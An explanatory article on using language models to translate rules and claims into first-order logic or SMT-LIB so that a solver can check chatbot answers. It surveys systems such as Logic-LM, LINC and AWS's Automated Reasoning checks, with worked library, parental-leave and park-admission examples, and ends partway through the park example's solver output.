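# Translating text into SMT-LIB or first-order logic with language models: how reliable it is and how to check it

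## What is translated, and what a solver can then decide

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and exact meanings. Large language models now do most of this translating. A computer can reason over formulas without guesswork. Once a rule and a claim about it are written as formulas, a solver (a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together) can often settle whether the claim follows from the rule. An airline could use this to check its chatbot's answers about refunds before a customer acts on them. The translation is the weak point because no program can decide whether a formula means the same thing as an English sentence.

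Most of this work translates text into one of two formal languages, first-order logic or SMT-LIB. First-order logic describes objects, their properties and the relations between them. It joins statements with connectives such as "and" and "if ... then", and it has two quantifiers, "for all" and "there exists". SMT-LIB is the standard input language of SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, such as Microsoft's Z3. The theories, such as arithmetic, are built into the solver, so it needs no extra axioms to determine that 45 is greater than 30.

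### One rule and one claim

Suppose a library has this rule: "Anyone who has been a member for at least 30 days may borrow films." Its chatbot tells a visitor: "Ana has been a member for 45 days, so she may borrow films." In first-order logic, with numbers added, the rule and the claim look like this:

- Rule: ∀x (days(x) ≥ 30 → MayBorrow(x))
- Premise: days(ana) = 45
- Conclusion: MayBorrow(ana)

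The sign ∀x means "for every x", where x stands for any person. The arrow → means "if ... then". The function days gives each person a number, MayBorrow is a predicate (a property that a person has or lacks), and ana is a constant naming one person. The translation splits the claim into a premise, which is assumed, and a conclusion, which is claimed to follow from it. Other formulas use ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", ↔ for "exactly when" and ∃x for "there exists an x".

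Here is the same material as an SMT-LIB script, ready for a solver:

```
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-sort Person 0)
(declare-fun days (Person) Int)
(declare-fun mayBorrow (Person) Bool)
(declare-const ana Person)
(assert (forall ((x Person))
  (=> (>= (days x) 30) (mayBorrow x))))
(assert (= (days ana) 45))
(assert (not (mayBorrow ana)))
(check-sat)
```

The operator comes first, so "45 ≥ 30" becomes `(>= 45 30)`. Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026) explain in *The SMT-LIB Standard* that they chose this syntax mainly to make it easy for programs to parse, with human readability second. The first line lets the script use everything the solver supports. The next four lines declare the vocabulary, which consists of a type, Person (the 0 means that it takes no parameters), a function from persons to whole numbers (`Int`), a function from persons to true or false (`Bool`), and the constant ana.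 Each `assert` line adds a formula that must hold. `forall` is ∀ and `=>` is the arrow. The last formula is the conclusion with `not` in front of it. This negation is deliberate, and the method depends on it.

### What the solver's answers mean

On `check-sat`, the solver searches for a situation that makes every asserted formula true. Here, a situation consists of a set of people, a number of days for each of them, and a decision about who may borrow films. Barrett and colleagues allow three answers. `sat` (satisfiable) means the solver has found such a situation, `unsat` (unsatisfiable) means it has established that none exists, and `unknown` means the search was inconclusive.

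A conclusion is entailed when it is true in every situation in which the rules and premises are true. The solver can't list all those situations, so it searches for a counter-example, a situation in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion fails. If none exists, the conclusion follows. In the library script, a counter-example would have to give Ana 45 days of membership. The rule would then let her borrow films, which contradicts the last assertion. The solver therefore returns `unsat`, which means the chatbot's conclusion is entailed.

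Changing 45 to 20 makes the answer `sat`. The solver can then print a counterexample, in which Ana has 20 days and may not borrow films. This does not show that the claim is false, because the rule does not determine whether newer members may borrow films. A second script that asserts `(mayBorrow ana)` without the `not` would also return `sat`. The rules would contradict the claim only if that second script returned `unsat`.

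If the rules and premises contradict each other, no situation satisfies them, so the test returns `unsat` for any conclusion and the proof is vacuous. Running the script without the negated conclusion reveals the contradiction, because the result is still `unsat`.

No solver can avoid the answer `unknown` entirely, because Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide entailment for every first-order formula. Designers therefore often restrict the language. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an Amazon Web Services system that checks chatbot answers against company policies and uses no quantifiers. Their reason is that people write such policies for other people to read, so the rules rarely need complex quantification. Without quantifiers, the library rule loses its x and concerns a single customer: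 `(=> (>= daysOfMembership 30) mayBorrowFilms)`. The system still allows multiplication of whole numbers, though, and products of unknown whole numbers are enough to make the general problem undecidable again.

### Three ways to fail

A formula may not parse. It may parse and mean something other than the sentence. Or the solver may run out of time.

Parsing failures are easy to detect because the standard requires an error message. They were also common in early systems. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used language models to translate reasoning problems for a theorem prover, and found syntax errors in 38% of the translations by StarCoder+ (a small open model), 24% of those by GPT-3.5 and 13% of those by GPT-4. The most common error was using one symbol in two incompatible ways, as with Summer(July4) and Loves(Alex, Summer) in the same problem. Time-outs are also easy to detect,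 since the solver returns `unknown`, or nothing before the deadline, but they leave the claim unchecked.

A translation with the wrong meaning usually triggers no error or warning. Suppose the library's rule had been "Only people who have been members for at least 30 days may borrow films." Then 30 days of membership is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the library might also require a deposit. The right formula is ∀x (MayBorrow(x) → days(x) ≥ 30). If the language model reverses the arrow, it produces exactly the script above, the solver returns `unsat`, and the checker approves the chatbot's claim. The proof is correct, but it shows that Ana may borrow films under a rule the library never made. The solver received only the formulas, not the sentence, so its output could not have revealed the mistake. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this guarantee as holding only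 "with respect to the parsed specification".

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) sent the solver's error messages back to the language model and asked for a repair, which fixed many syntax errors but did little to correct the meaning of the translations. On FOLIO, an expert-written set of reasoning problems, the share of GPT-4's translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, while the share of those that led to the right answer went from 80.4% to 79.9%. With GPT-3.5, the first figure rose from 66.7% to 84.3% and the second from 61.8% to 64.3%. The share of right answers is only a rough measure of correct translation, since a wrong formula can give the right answer by luck, and Olausson and colleagues found mistakes in 22 of the 204 FOLIO problems they checked. But a fifth of GPT-4's runnable translations gave wrong answers, which is too many for mistakes in the benchmark alone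 to explain.

A solver can detect some wrong translations. Ye and colleagues point out that it can report when formulas conflict, such as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, or when they allow several answers to a question that should have one. Their system can then decline to answer. This check misses errors that cause neither problem, such as the reversed arrow.

The direction of a mistake matters as well. In this kind of logic, adding a premise can never remove a conclusion, so a translation that makes the rules stronger than the text, or the conclusion weaker than the claim, can create a proof that should not exist. The opposite mistakes can block a proof that should exist. In one of Olausson and colleagues' examples, the model packed a description into the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician(HeinrichSchmidt), so the prover could not derive German(HeinrichSchmidt) and returned "Uncertain" for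 a true conclusion. A blocked proof is a nuisance, but an unwarranted one is much worse for anyone who relies on approvals.

### What counts as a faithful translation

A translation is faithful when the formula is true in exactly the situations where the sentence is true under one of its admissible meanings, or readings. For example, "Members may borrow films after 30 days" can be read as permitting people who have been members for at least 30 days to borrow films, without ruling out newer members: ∀x (days(x) ≥ 30 → MayBorrow(x)). It can also be read as excluding newer members: ∀x (days(x) ≥ 30 ↔ MayBorrow(x)). Each formula is faithful to its own reading, and only the library can settle which one it meant.

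This definition is strict, and a computer cannot apply it. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, which reviews 81 papers, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues distinguish the criterion that specifies what "same meaning" amounts to for a given task from the computable approximation that a researcher actually runs. They also accept that formal languages cannot capture every aspect of an ordinary sentence, so in practice the criterion covers the aspects that matter for the task. The library formulas, for example, can leave out the pleasure of watching films but not the deposit. Every check on translations is a computable approximation to the criterion, so it is useful to ask which unfaithful formulas each check lets through.

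### Counting the mistakes

A false approval is a claim that the checker reports as valid although it does not follow from the source text. To count false approvals, someone first has to judge each claim against the text by other means, usually by hand. Here is an invented tally of ten decisions:

| | Claim really follows | Claim does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Checker approves | 3 | 1 |
| Checker does not approve | 2 | 4 |

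Precision is the share of approvals that are right, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of valid claims that the checker approves, here 3 of 5, or 60%. The soundness rate, which An and colleagues define for their service, is one minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals, here 1 − 1/10, or 90%. The name can be a little misleading, because in logic a proof system is sound if it proves only what follows from its premises. A solver can be fully sound in that sense even when the whole process, including translation, has a poor soundness rate.

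The soundness rate also depends on which claims people submit. If ten more claims arrive, all invalid, and the checker refuses them all, the rate rises to 95% while precision stays at 75%. A checker that refuses everything has a soundness rate of 100%, so An and colleagues also report recall. They prefer the soundness rate because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval. Someone looking at a single approval needs precision instead.

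In the paper's own results, the service at its strictest setting made 1,689 decisions and approved 179 claims, 10 of them wrongly. Its soundness rate was 99.4%, meaning that 99.4% of all its decisions were something other than a wrong approval. Its precision, the share of approvals that were right, was 94.4%, so about one approval in eighteen was false. The service approved 169 of the 1,131 valid claims, a recall of 14.9%.

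### Where the method came from

Mensfelt and colleagues trace the translation of sentences into logic back to the early decades of artificial intelligence, when researchers wrote programs that modelled language with formal logic. They follow it from there to semantic parsing, the field that translates sentences into formal representations of their meaning. Early translators relied on rules, and later ones on neural networks. The word "autoformalisation" dates from 2018 and at first meant translating mathematics for proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs. Researchers later applied the word to everyday reasoning.

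In 2023 three systems divided the work as in the library example, with a language model translating and a solver reasoning. Logic-LM chose among four formal languages and four solvers according to the type of problem. SatLM wrote every problem as constraints for Z3. LINC used first-order logic and the prover Prover9, and took a majority vote over ten attempts. All three teams compared their systems with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step in words. A solver helps most when the sentences are simple and the deductions long. On ProofWriter, a set of synthetic puzzles that need up to five steps of deduction, LINC with GPT-4 scored 98.3%, about 26 points ahead of chain-of-thought. On FOLIO, which has more natural prose, LINC scored 72.5% and chain-of-thought 75.3%, a difference too small to be significant. The Logic-LM team reported a gain on FOLIO with GPT-4, 78.9%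 against 70.6%, but their system fell back on chain-of-thought whenever a formula failed to run, which may explain part of the gain.

The language models in those experiments are now several generations old, and translation has improved. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) tested four newer models and gave them the symbols to use, so that it measured translation separately from the choice of symbols. The models produced a formula equivalent to the reference formula (true in exactly the same situations) for between 72% and 94% of sentences, depending on the model and the dataset. The lower figures come from FOLIO, where Brunello and colleagues found that at least 93 of 1,565 reference formulas were wrong, so those figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy.

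The way these translations are used has changed more than their accuracy. The 2023 systems translated each puzzle's background facts and question together, and researchers scored the systems on whether they answered correctly. An and colleagues translate the source text once, into a policy model (the vocabulary plus the logical rules), which experts can inspect and correct before the service checks thousands of claims against it.

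## Turning the source text into a vocabulary and rules

The library script declared its symbols before it stated any rule. A longer source text needs the same preparation. Someone, or some program, has to decide which types, variables and predicates the rules may use, and that choice limits what every later formula can express. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, illustrate this with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". They give three formulas for it:

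- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
- ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

All three are correct translations, but PassedSomeExam describes only the student, so no rule written with it can refer to a particular exam. Passed(x, y) represents exams but not grades. Which formula is best depends on what the rest of the text discusses.

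Renaming Student to P1 and Exam to P2 would not change the solver's answers. People and language models do rely on the names, so the survey treats a vocabulary as the symbols plus a description of what each one means and any background facts, such as that no cube is a tetrahedron.

### Fixed in advance or invented for each text

A team can define the vocabulary first and require every formula to use it, or let the language model invent symbols as it translates. Nearly all the methods in the survey let the model invent them.

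The main argument for a fixed vocabulary is that it makes translations comparable. A solver can test whether two formulas are equivalent only if they share symbols, because it treats Passed and HasPassed as no more related than Passed and Owns. Shared symbols also let the solver combine rules. In *NL2Logic*, Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026) point out that their translator, which handles one sentence at a time, turns "John is the father of Alice" and "John is the parent of Alice" into two separate relations, so the solver can't derive the second sentence from the first. A vocabulary designed for both sentences could use the relation parent throughout and express "father" as a male parent.

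A model that invents its own symbols needs no preparation and can always make up a predicate, whereas a fixed vocabulary takes work to build and has gaps. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translated 227 rules from two Texas legal codes, using a fixed vocabulary for each code. For 26 of the rules, at least one of the two language models never produced translations that agreed with each other, whichever repair method they tried. Missing predicates were one of four recurring causes. When the vocabulary lacked a concept, the model approximated it with a different substitute each time.

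A middle course is to build a vocabulary from the whole text first, then translate using only that vocabulary. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) does this for single reasoning problems. The method generates predicates from the premises and the conclusion together, then writes every formula with them. The quality of the resulting vocabulary is hard to judge. Brunello and colleagues found no study that scores vocabularies directly. Researchers instead take a correct formula as evidence that its symbols were adequate.

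### Amazon's Policy Model Creator

An and colleagues follow the middle course for whole documents, with a program called the Policy Model Creator. Their worked example is a short policy on park admission, which comes to this:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off. Any discount brings a flat $10 processing fee.
- Visitors may pay up to half of their final admission with credits. A credit is worth $1, costs $0.60 and comes in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
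- The final expense carries a 10% federal tax.

The program first cuts the document into spans of text, because language models reason less reliably over long inputs full of irrelevant material. For each span, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and turns them into types, variables and rules. It keeps the span's earlier declarations in its context, so that it doesn't declare the same thing twice. A variable can be a whole number, a real number, true or false, or one value from a list. In the park model, for example, `ageClass` can take the value `SENIOR`. Two of the park's rules look like this:

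```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)
```

The low-season rule doesn't set the fee for the rest of the year, so the policy model also needs something like `(=> (not isLowSeason) (= admissionFee baseFee))`. Without it, a $2 ticket in high season would satisfy the constraints.

The credit rule limits credits to half of `feeAfterDiscount`, which its description defines as the fee after discounts and before tax. The park's wording is "final admission", which could include the tax. By choosing this variable, the language model resolved an ambiguity in the wording, and a reader would have to compare the description with the text to notice.

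Some of the model's output will not parse or will break a type rule, for instance by adding a number to a truth value. The Policy Model Creator then repeatedly sends the faulty declarations back to the language model with the reason for the failure and asks for a repair. Amrollahi and colleagues allow up to five such attempts per formula, which was enough for every Texas rule except one that GPT-5.2 never wrote in a valid form. Pan and colleagues found with Logic-LM, however, that this kind of repair does little to correct a formula's meaning. A model can make a formula parse by deleting the condition that caused the error, for example.

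### Merging the variables

Each span now has its own variables, so two spans may use different names for the same thing. In the park policy, the paragraph on seniors might produce `discountRate` and the paragraph on credits `discountPercent`. The program computes an embedding of each variable, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It groups variables whose embeddings have high cosine similarity and replaces each group with a single variable. If variables share a name but fall into different groups, the program gives them new names. It then updates the rules to match and drops exact duplicates.

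But similar wording doesn't guarantee the same meaning. The park model contains both `admissionFee` and `feeAfterDiscount`. Suppose the program merged them into one variable, `fee`. The rule for a senior without credits, `feeAfterDiscount = 0.6 × admissionFee + 10`, would become `fee = 0.6 × fee + 10`, which is true only when the fee is $25. The low-season rule sets the same fee at $37.50, so the solver would find no solution for a senior without credits visiting in the low season.

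The program can also leave two variables for the same concept. AWS's troubleshooting guide gives the example of `monthsOfService` as a surplus variable for length of employment. If the rule on parental leave uses `tenureMonths` and the translated claim uses `monthsOfService`, the solver can't connect them. The remedy is to delete one variable, update the rules, and write a description of the other that covers every way people refer to the concept. An incomplete description can also cause unit errors. In another of the guide's examples, it leads the model to translate "2 years" as `tenureMonths = 2`.

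A wrong merge is more dangerous than a missed one. Merging two variables has the same effect as adding a premise that they are always equal, so a wrong merge can lead to a false approval, while a missed merge can only block proofs. An and colleagues report no error rate for either mistake.

### Exceptions and structural checks

Cutting a document into spans can also separate a rule from its exceptions. An and colleagues found this repeatedly when they translated Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel although their flight operated. Later it lists special circumstances in which such passengers can get a refund after all. The program produced two rules:

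```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

Under the formal rules, a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated is both eligible and ineligible for a refund. The service treated a question about such a passenger as contradicting the policy, although the airline's text answers it clearly. To fix this, someone has to add the exceptions to the condition of the no-refund rule.

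The park policy has the same problem. Translated literally, the senior discount becomes `(=> (= ageClass SENIOR) (= discountRate 0.4))`, and the cap on credit users becomes `(=> (> customerCredits 0.0) (<= discountRate 0.25))`. These rules contradict each other for a senior who uses credits, so the solver would infer that seniors never use credits and could approve claims about seniors on that basis.

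After merging, a linter, which is a program that looks for suspicious patterns without knowing what the text means, checks the policy model for unused variables and types, contradictory rules, and groups of rules unconnected to the others. According to AWS, conflicting rules make the service treat every request as impossible, and an unused variable can make the translation of a claim ambiguous. But the linter never compares the rules with the document, so a model that had turned the park's 75% into 57% would pass. The two discount rules for seniors could also pass if the linter looks only for outright contradictions, because visitors under 65 satisfy both.

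An and colleagues also ran the program on a 274-page document with about 500 tokens (word pieces) per page. It produced 600 types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, and the totals grew smoothly with the number of pages. The test did not measure correctness. There are more variables than rules, which might mean that merging missed many duplicates, or that the document covers many subjects with a few rules each.

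Few people would read 1,467 rules with equal care. For their main benchmark, An and colleagues used policy models that nobody had corrected by hand. They describe numerical tables, cross-references and implicit assumptions as hard to translate without human help. To make translation easier, AWS recommends source documents in which each rule states a condition and an outcome. Its *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns against trying to capture everything at once.

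### A vocabulary drafted by hand

Amrollahi and colleagues put more human work into the vocabulary. They worked with 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. For each code, they drafted a small vocabulary by hand from a few pilot rules, then asked a language model to add the types, predicates and lists of values that the remaining rules needed. They reviewed the additions, removed or rewrote the bad ones, and repeated this until they were satisfied with the coverage. The result has close to 200 predicates.

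Their appendix gives the principles they used in the review. Each predicate should express one concept, and actions and their qualifiers should be separate predicates that a formula can combine. This avoids the fault that Olausson and colleagues saw in NaziGermanPolitician, which hid the fact that the man was German. Related things should share one type, with a function that gives their kind, so the traffic vocabulary has a single type for vehicles and not one for trucks and another for buses. Predicates about things that change take a time as their last argument. These are some of the traffic declarations:

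```
(declare-sort Vehicle 0)
(declare-fun kind (Vehicle) VehicleKind)
(declare-fun on_roadway (Vehicle Roadway Int) Bool)
(declare-fun speed (Vehicle Int) Real)
```

Here `(speed v t)` is the speed of vehicle v at time t. The function follows another of the principles, which is to keep numerical limits out of predicate names. Because arithmetic is built in, the solver can work out from `(> (speed v t) 60.0)` that a truck doing 75 is over the limit. It couldn't do this with a predicate such as `exceedsSixty`, because it doesn't interpret predicate names. The same function also works for every other speed limit in the code.

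One of the principles is to replace long lists, such as the protected species in the wildlife code, with a single predicate, `protected_by_code`, that has no definition. This keeps the vocabulary small, but the solver then can't work out that a particular animal is protected, so a premise has to state that fact.

Amrollahi and colleagues did not try the same rules with an automatically built vocabulary, so we can't tell how much their careful work on the vocabulary helped. Even a good vocabulary doesn't account for exceptions stated elsewhere in the document. The team translated each rule in isolation and names cross-references between sections as a limitation.

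### Building the formula in steps

Putra and colleagues' system turns sentences into formulas by first building a syntax tree, in which each connective or quantifier branches into the parts it joins. For each sentence, the language model decides whether the outermost structure is a single fact, a quantifier or a connective. It then rewrites the parts as shorter sentences and treats each of them the same way. For example, "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine" first becomes "for all x" and a shorter sentence about x, and ends as ∀x (Drink(x) → Dependent(x)). An ordinary program, not the language model, then goes through the tree twice, declaring every symbol on the first pass and writing the formulas on the second.

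Dividing each sentence into a tree from the top down removes most syntax errors. Putra and colleagues tested this method on 13 small and medium-sized open models against a baseline that restricts the model, token by token, to what the grammar allows. On FOLIO, the share of sentences with well-formed formulas rose from 34% to 92%, averaged over the models. The share of problems with the right answer rose only from 24% to 36%, and guessing among the three possible answers would get about a third. The two larger Gemma models did worse with the tree than without it, with Gemma-2-27b falling from 61% to 40%. Putra and colleagues suspect that some FOLIO sentences do not divide neatly from the top down.

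On ProofWriter, whose sentences are simpler, replacing Logic-LM's translation step with this method raised accuracy from 60% to 90% for Gemma-2-27b and from 40% to 91% for Llama-3.1-8b, counting only problems whose formulas ran. But the parser sometimes got stuck in a loop on sentences like "John is unable to walk". It split off a "not", rewrote the rest as "John is not unable to walk", found another "not" there, and never stopped.

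*Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents NL2FOL, a system that translates short arguments into logic so that a solver can detect fallacies. One example argues that all tall people like cheese because one tall man loves it. Through a chain of prompts, the model extracts one kind of information at a time. It first separates the claim from the conclusion and lists the things the argument mentions. It then works out how those things are related (the man is one of the people), which guides the choice between "for all" and "there exists". Next it lists the properties, such as Tall and Love, and looks for implications between them. Finally, the model writes the formula, and a compiler converts it to SMT-LIB. Every intermediate result is short enough to read, so a person can find the step that went wrong.

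When Lalwani and colleagues asked models for the formula in a single prompt, one Llama model produced nothing, and over 95% of the larger models' outputs had syntax errors. Their prompt and format probably contributed to this error rate as much as the task did, since direct translation in LINC produced far fewer syntax errors.

On an even mix of valid arguments and fallacies from quiz websites, GPT-4o classified 96% correctly when it judged the arguments directly, without a formula, and 78% with NL2FOL. When the fallacies came from climate news instead, direct judgement got 70% right and NL2FOL 80%. Lalwani and colleagues suggest that the quiz material was already in the models' training data, which would explain part of the difference.

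Much of NL2FOL's accuracy comes from the step that looks for implications between properties. Without it, accuracy on the quiz fallacies was 54%, barely above chance. This step also fails most often, accounting for 54 of 100 wrong answers, compared with 13 for writing the formula. In the cheese example, it correctly added that whoever loves cheese likes it, but also added the false premise that whoever likes cheese loves it. The false premise did no harm there, but one like it can make a fallacy look valid.

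### Fine-tuned translators

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned six open models on about 36,000 sentences paired with formulas, and tested them on almost 10,000 more. They counted a translation as right if it was equivalent to the reference formula. They also repeated the count after treating predicates with similar spelling as the same. The best model, Flan-T5-XXL, has 11 billion parameters, and its score depended heavily on what it received along with the sentence:

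| Flan-T5-XXL received | Equivalent to the reference | With similar names matched |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence only | 38.8% | 54.8% |
| The sentence and the correct predicates | 70.3% | almost unchanged |
| The same, plus predicates from five other formulas | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| The sentence and predicates that a model had predicted | 28.3% | 39.0% |

Supplying the predicates raised the score by about 15 points, even after allowing for spelling differences. Vossel and colleagues conclude that choosing predicates, rather than logical structure, is the main bottleneck. Predicting the predicates first made results worse, but this may not apply to methods that build a policy model's vocabulary before its rules. The dataset contains almost 63,000 different predicates, and a sensible synonym for the reference's name counts as an error. A policy model has no reference names to match, because whatever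 names the program uses become the standard.

GPT-4o, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 18.2%, or 29.1% when similar names were matched. This comparison favors the fine-tuned models because they had learned the dataset's naming habits. The newer general models in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* were given the symbols and did better than Flan-T5-XXL did with the correct predicates, although on different test data. In *VeriTrans*, where the symbols were already known, Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026) improved GPT-4o-mini by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points by fine-tuning it on 100 to 150 examples. Their system receives a list of symbols with each item and translates into propositional logic, which joins whole statements with connectives and has no objects or quantifiers.

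The row with surplus predicates is closest to how a checker is used in practice, because whoever translates a claim gets the whole vocabulary and must find the few symbols that apply. The surplus predicates lowered Flan-T5-XXL's score by about one point. But they came from only five other formulas, while the vocabulary of Amazon's 274-page document has nearly two thousand variables.

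## Translating a claim and reading the verdict

Checking a claim against a policy model requires translating the claim into the policy model's vocabulary. An and colleagues call the part of Amazon's service that does this the Answer Verifier. Its language models turn a question and a chatbot's answer into pairs, each made up of premises and a conclusion, and may use only the policy model's variables.

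AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a page of the service's documentation, has an example from a staff handbook. An employee writes that she works full-time, has been with the company for 18 months, and wants to know whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. The translation is short:

- Premises: isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18
- Conclusion: eligibleForParentalLeave = true

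The handbook's rule is `(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`, so the conclusion follows.

### Which side a fact belongs on

In this example the question supplies the premises and the answer supplies the conclusion, but answers often contain their own conditions. An and colleagues translate a chatbot's sentence, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", into the premise `(>= totalAdmissionFund 50)` and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`. Developers can label text as the user's or the chatbot's, but according to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the translation determines what counts as a premise, not the labels.

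That decision can change the verdict, because the solver assumes the premises and has to prove the conclusion. If the language model put the 18 months into the conclusion, the solver would have to prove from the handbook how long this employee has worked there. The handbook can't establish that, so the checker would not approve a correct answer.

The opposite mistake can produce a false approval. Suppose the chatbot tells an employee with 3 months' service, "You're eligible for parental leave, so we'll keep your job open," and the handbook guarantees the job of anyone who is eligible. If the language model makes eligibility a premise and the guaranteed job the conclusion, the conclusion follows. The solver never tests whether she is eligible, which is the part the chatbot got wrong. The safe translation puts both her eligibility and the job guarantee in the conclusion.

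Facts that the chatbot invents are harder to deal with. If the employee never mentioned her length of service and the chatbot replies that she qualifies because she has worked there for 18 months, it is reasonable to treat the 18 months as a premise. The solver then approves the answer. This approval means only that a full-time employee with 18 months' service qualifies, and someone still has to check that she is one. If she had written that she started 3 months ago, the premises would contain both `tenureMonths = 3` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the checker would detect the conflict.

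### The seven findings

The Answer Verifier gives each pair one of seven findings, which the table lists in order of precedence. M stands for the policy model's rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion. ⊨ means "entails", and ⊭ means "does not entail".

| Finding | Condition | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its formulas exceed the size limits | Split the input, or tell the user that nobody has verified the answer |
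| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree (by default, all three must) | Ask the user what they meant, and improve the variable descriptions |
| No translations | The language model can't express the text in the vocabulary | Add variables if the subject belongs in the policy, otherwise treat the text as off-topic |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | Ask the user to clear up contradictory facts, and if there are none, look for conflicting rules |
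| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | Rewrite the answer with the help of the rules it breaks, or block it |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Send the answer and keep the supporting rules as a record |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C | Add the missing condition to the answer, or ask the user about it |

The system detects ambiguity by having three language models translate the same text and comparing their formulas. A result of "too complex", "translation ambiguous" or "no translations" means the claim has not been tested against the rules.

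The solver distinguishes the other four findings in three runs. It first looks for a situation that satisfies both the rules and the premises. If there is none, the finding is "impossible". It then adds the conclusion, and if no situation remains, the conclusion contradicts the rules and the finding is "invalid". Finally, it replaces the conclusion with its negation. If no situation remains, the finding is "valid", and otherwise it is "satisfiable".

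The first run guards against vacuous proofs. Without it, every claim about the employee with both 3 and 18 months of service would get the finding "invalid", whatever its conclusion. A badly written rule can also produce the finding "impossible". If the policy model contains `eligibleForParentalLeave` as a rule with no condition, that rule makes everyone eligible. AWS warns that an employee who mentions not being eligible will then get the finding "impossible".

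Whether an answer is "invalid" or "satisfiable" depends on how the translator read the rule. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the rule "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave" and classes a chatbot's promise of leave to someone with 3 months of service as invalid. But a plain "if ... then" translation of that rule doesn't determine whether newer employees get leave, just as the library's rule didn't settle Ana's case when she had 20 days of membership, so the finding would be "satisfiable". The answer is invalid only if the policy model also denies leave to newer employees.

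The same page gives a clearer example of "satisfiable". A policy requires both a year of service and a form, HR-101. The chatbot tells someone with two years' service that they qualify and doesn't mention the form. This answer is consistent with the rules but doesn't follow from them.

A "valid" finding can rest on a bad rule, like the library's reversed arrow, but it lists the rules the proof used, so someone who knows the policy could notice the mistake. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends checking the translation before the rules when a result is surprising, because the translation is more often the cause.

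### What an approval covers

An answer can contain several claims and so receive several findings. The overall result is the worst of them, ranked from worst to best as ambiguous, impossible, invalid, satisfiable and valid.

A verdict doesn't cover text that the language models couldn't translate. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the claim may come back as valid. The finding will probably list the word "fake" among its untranslated premises, which AWS asks developers to treat as a warning. However, AWS's sample code for combining findings ranks "no translations" as less serious than "valid", so an answer with one proven claim and an untranslated remainder counts as valid overall unless the developer checks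 the untranslated text separately.

The service only returns findings, and the developer's application must then send, rewrite or withhold the answer. In two of the three ways of calling the service, the developer has to mark the text that needs checking. If the developer forgets, the request succeeds with no check and no error, and the only sign is a usage counter that stays at zero.

### The park claim

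The park policy from An and colleagues shows how much a verdict can depend on a rule that nobody in the conversation mentioned. A senior wants to visit in the low season, has $35.40, and asks whether she can get in. The chatbot replies, "No, $35.40 is not enough." All three language models produced the same translation:

```
Premises:    (and (= ageClass SENIOR) isLowSeason
                  (= totalAdmissionFund 35.4))
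Conclusion:  (not isEntryAllowed)
```

Her cost depends on whether she buys credits. Each credit costs $0.60 and pays for $1 of admission, but using any credits cuts her discount from 40% to 25%.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission (75% of $50) | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Share of the fee paid with credits | none | $15 |
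| Share of the fee paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | none | $9 |
| Spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short. With 15 credits she can get in and has about 6 cents left. No other number of credits works. Credits come in packs of five and may cover at most half of the $38.125, which rules out 20 or more. With 5 credits the total is $39.7375 and with 10 it is $37.5375, both more than she has.

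The solver finds both outcomes. Its answer includes two assignments, which are lists of values for the variables, and An and colleagues print these parts of them:

| | First assignment (claim false) | Second assignment (claim true) |
|---|---|---|
| Packs of credits bought | 3 | 0 |
| Credits used | 15 | not given |
| Price of the credits | $9 | not given |
| Cash left for the fee | $23.181 | not given |
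| Cash and credits together | $38.181 | not given |
| `finalAdmissionFee` | $38.125 | $35.75 |
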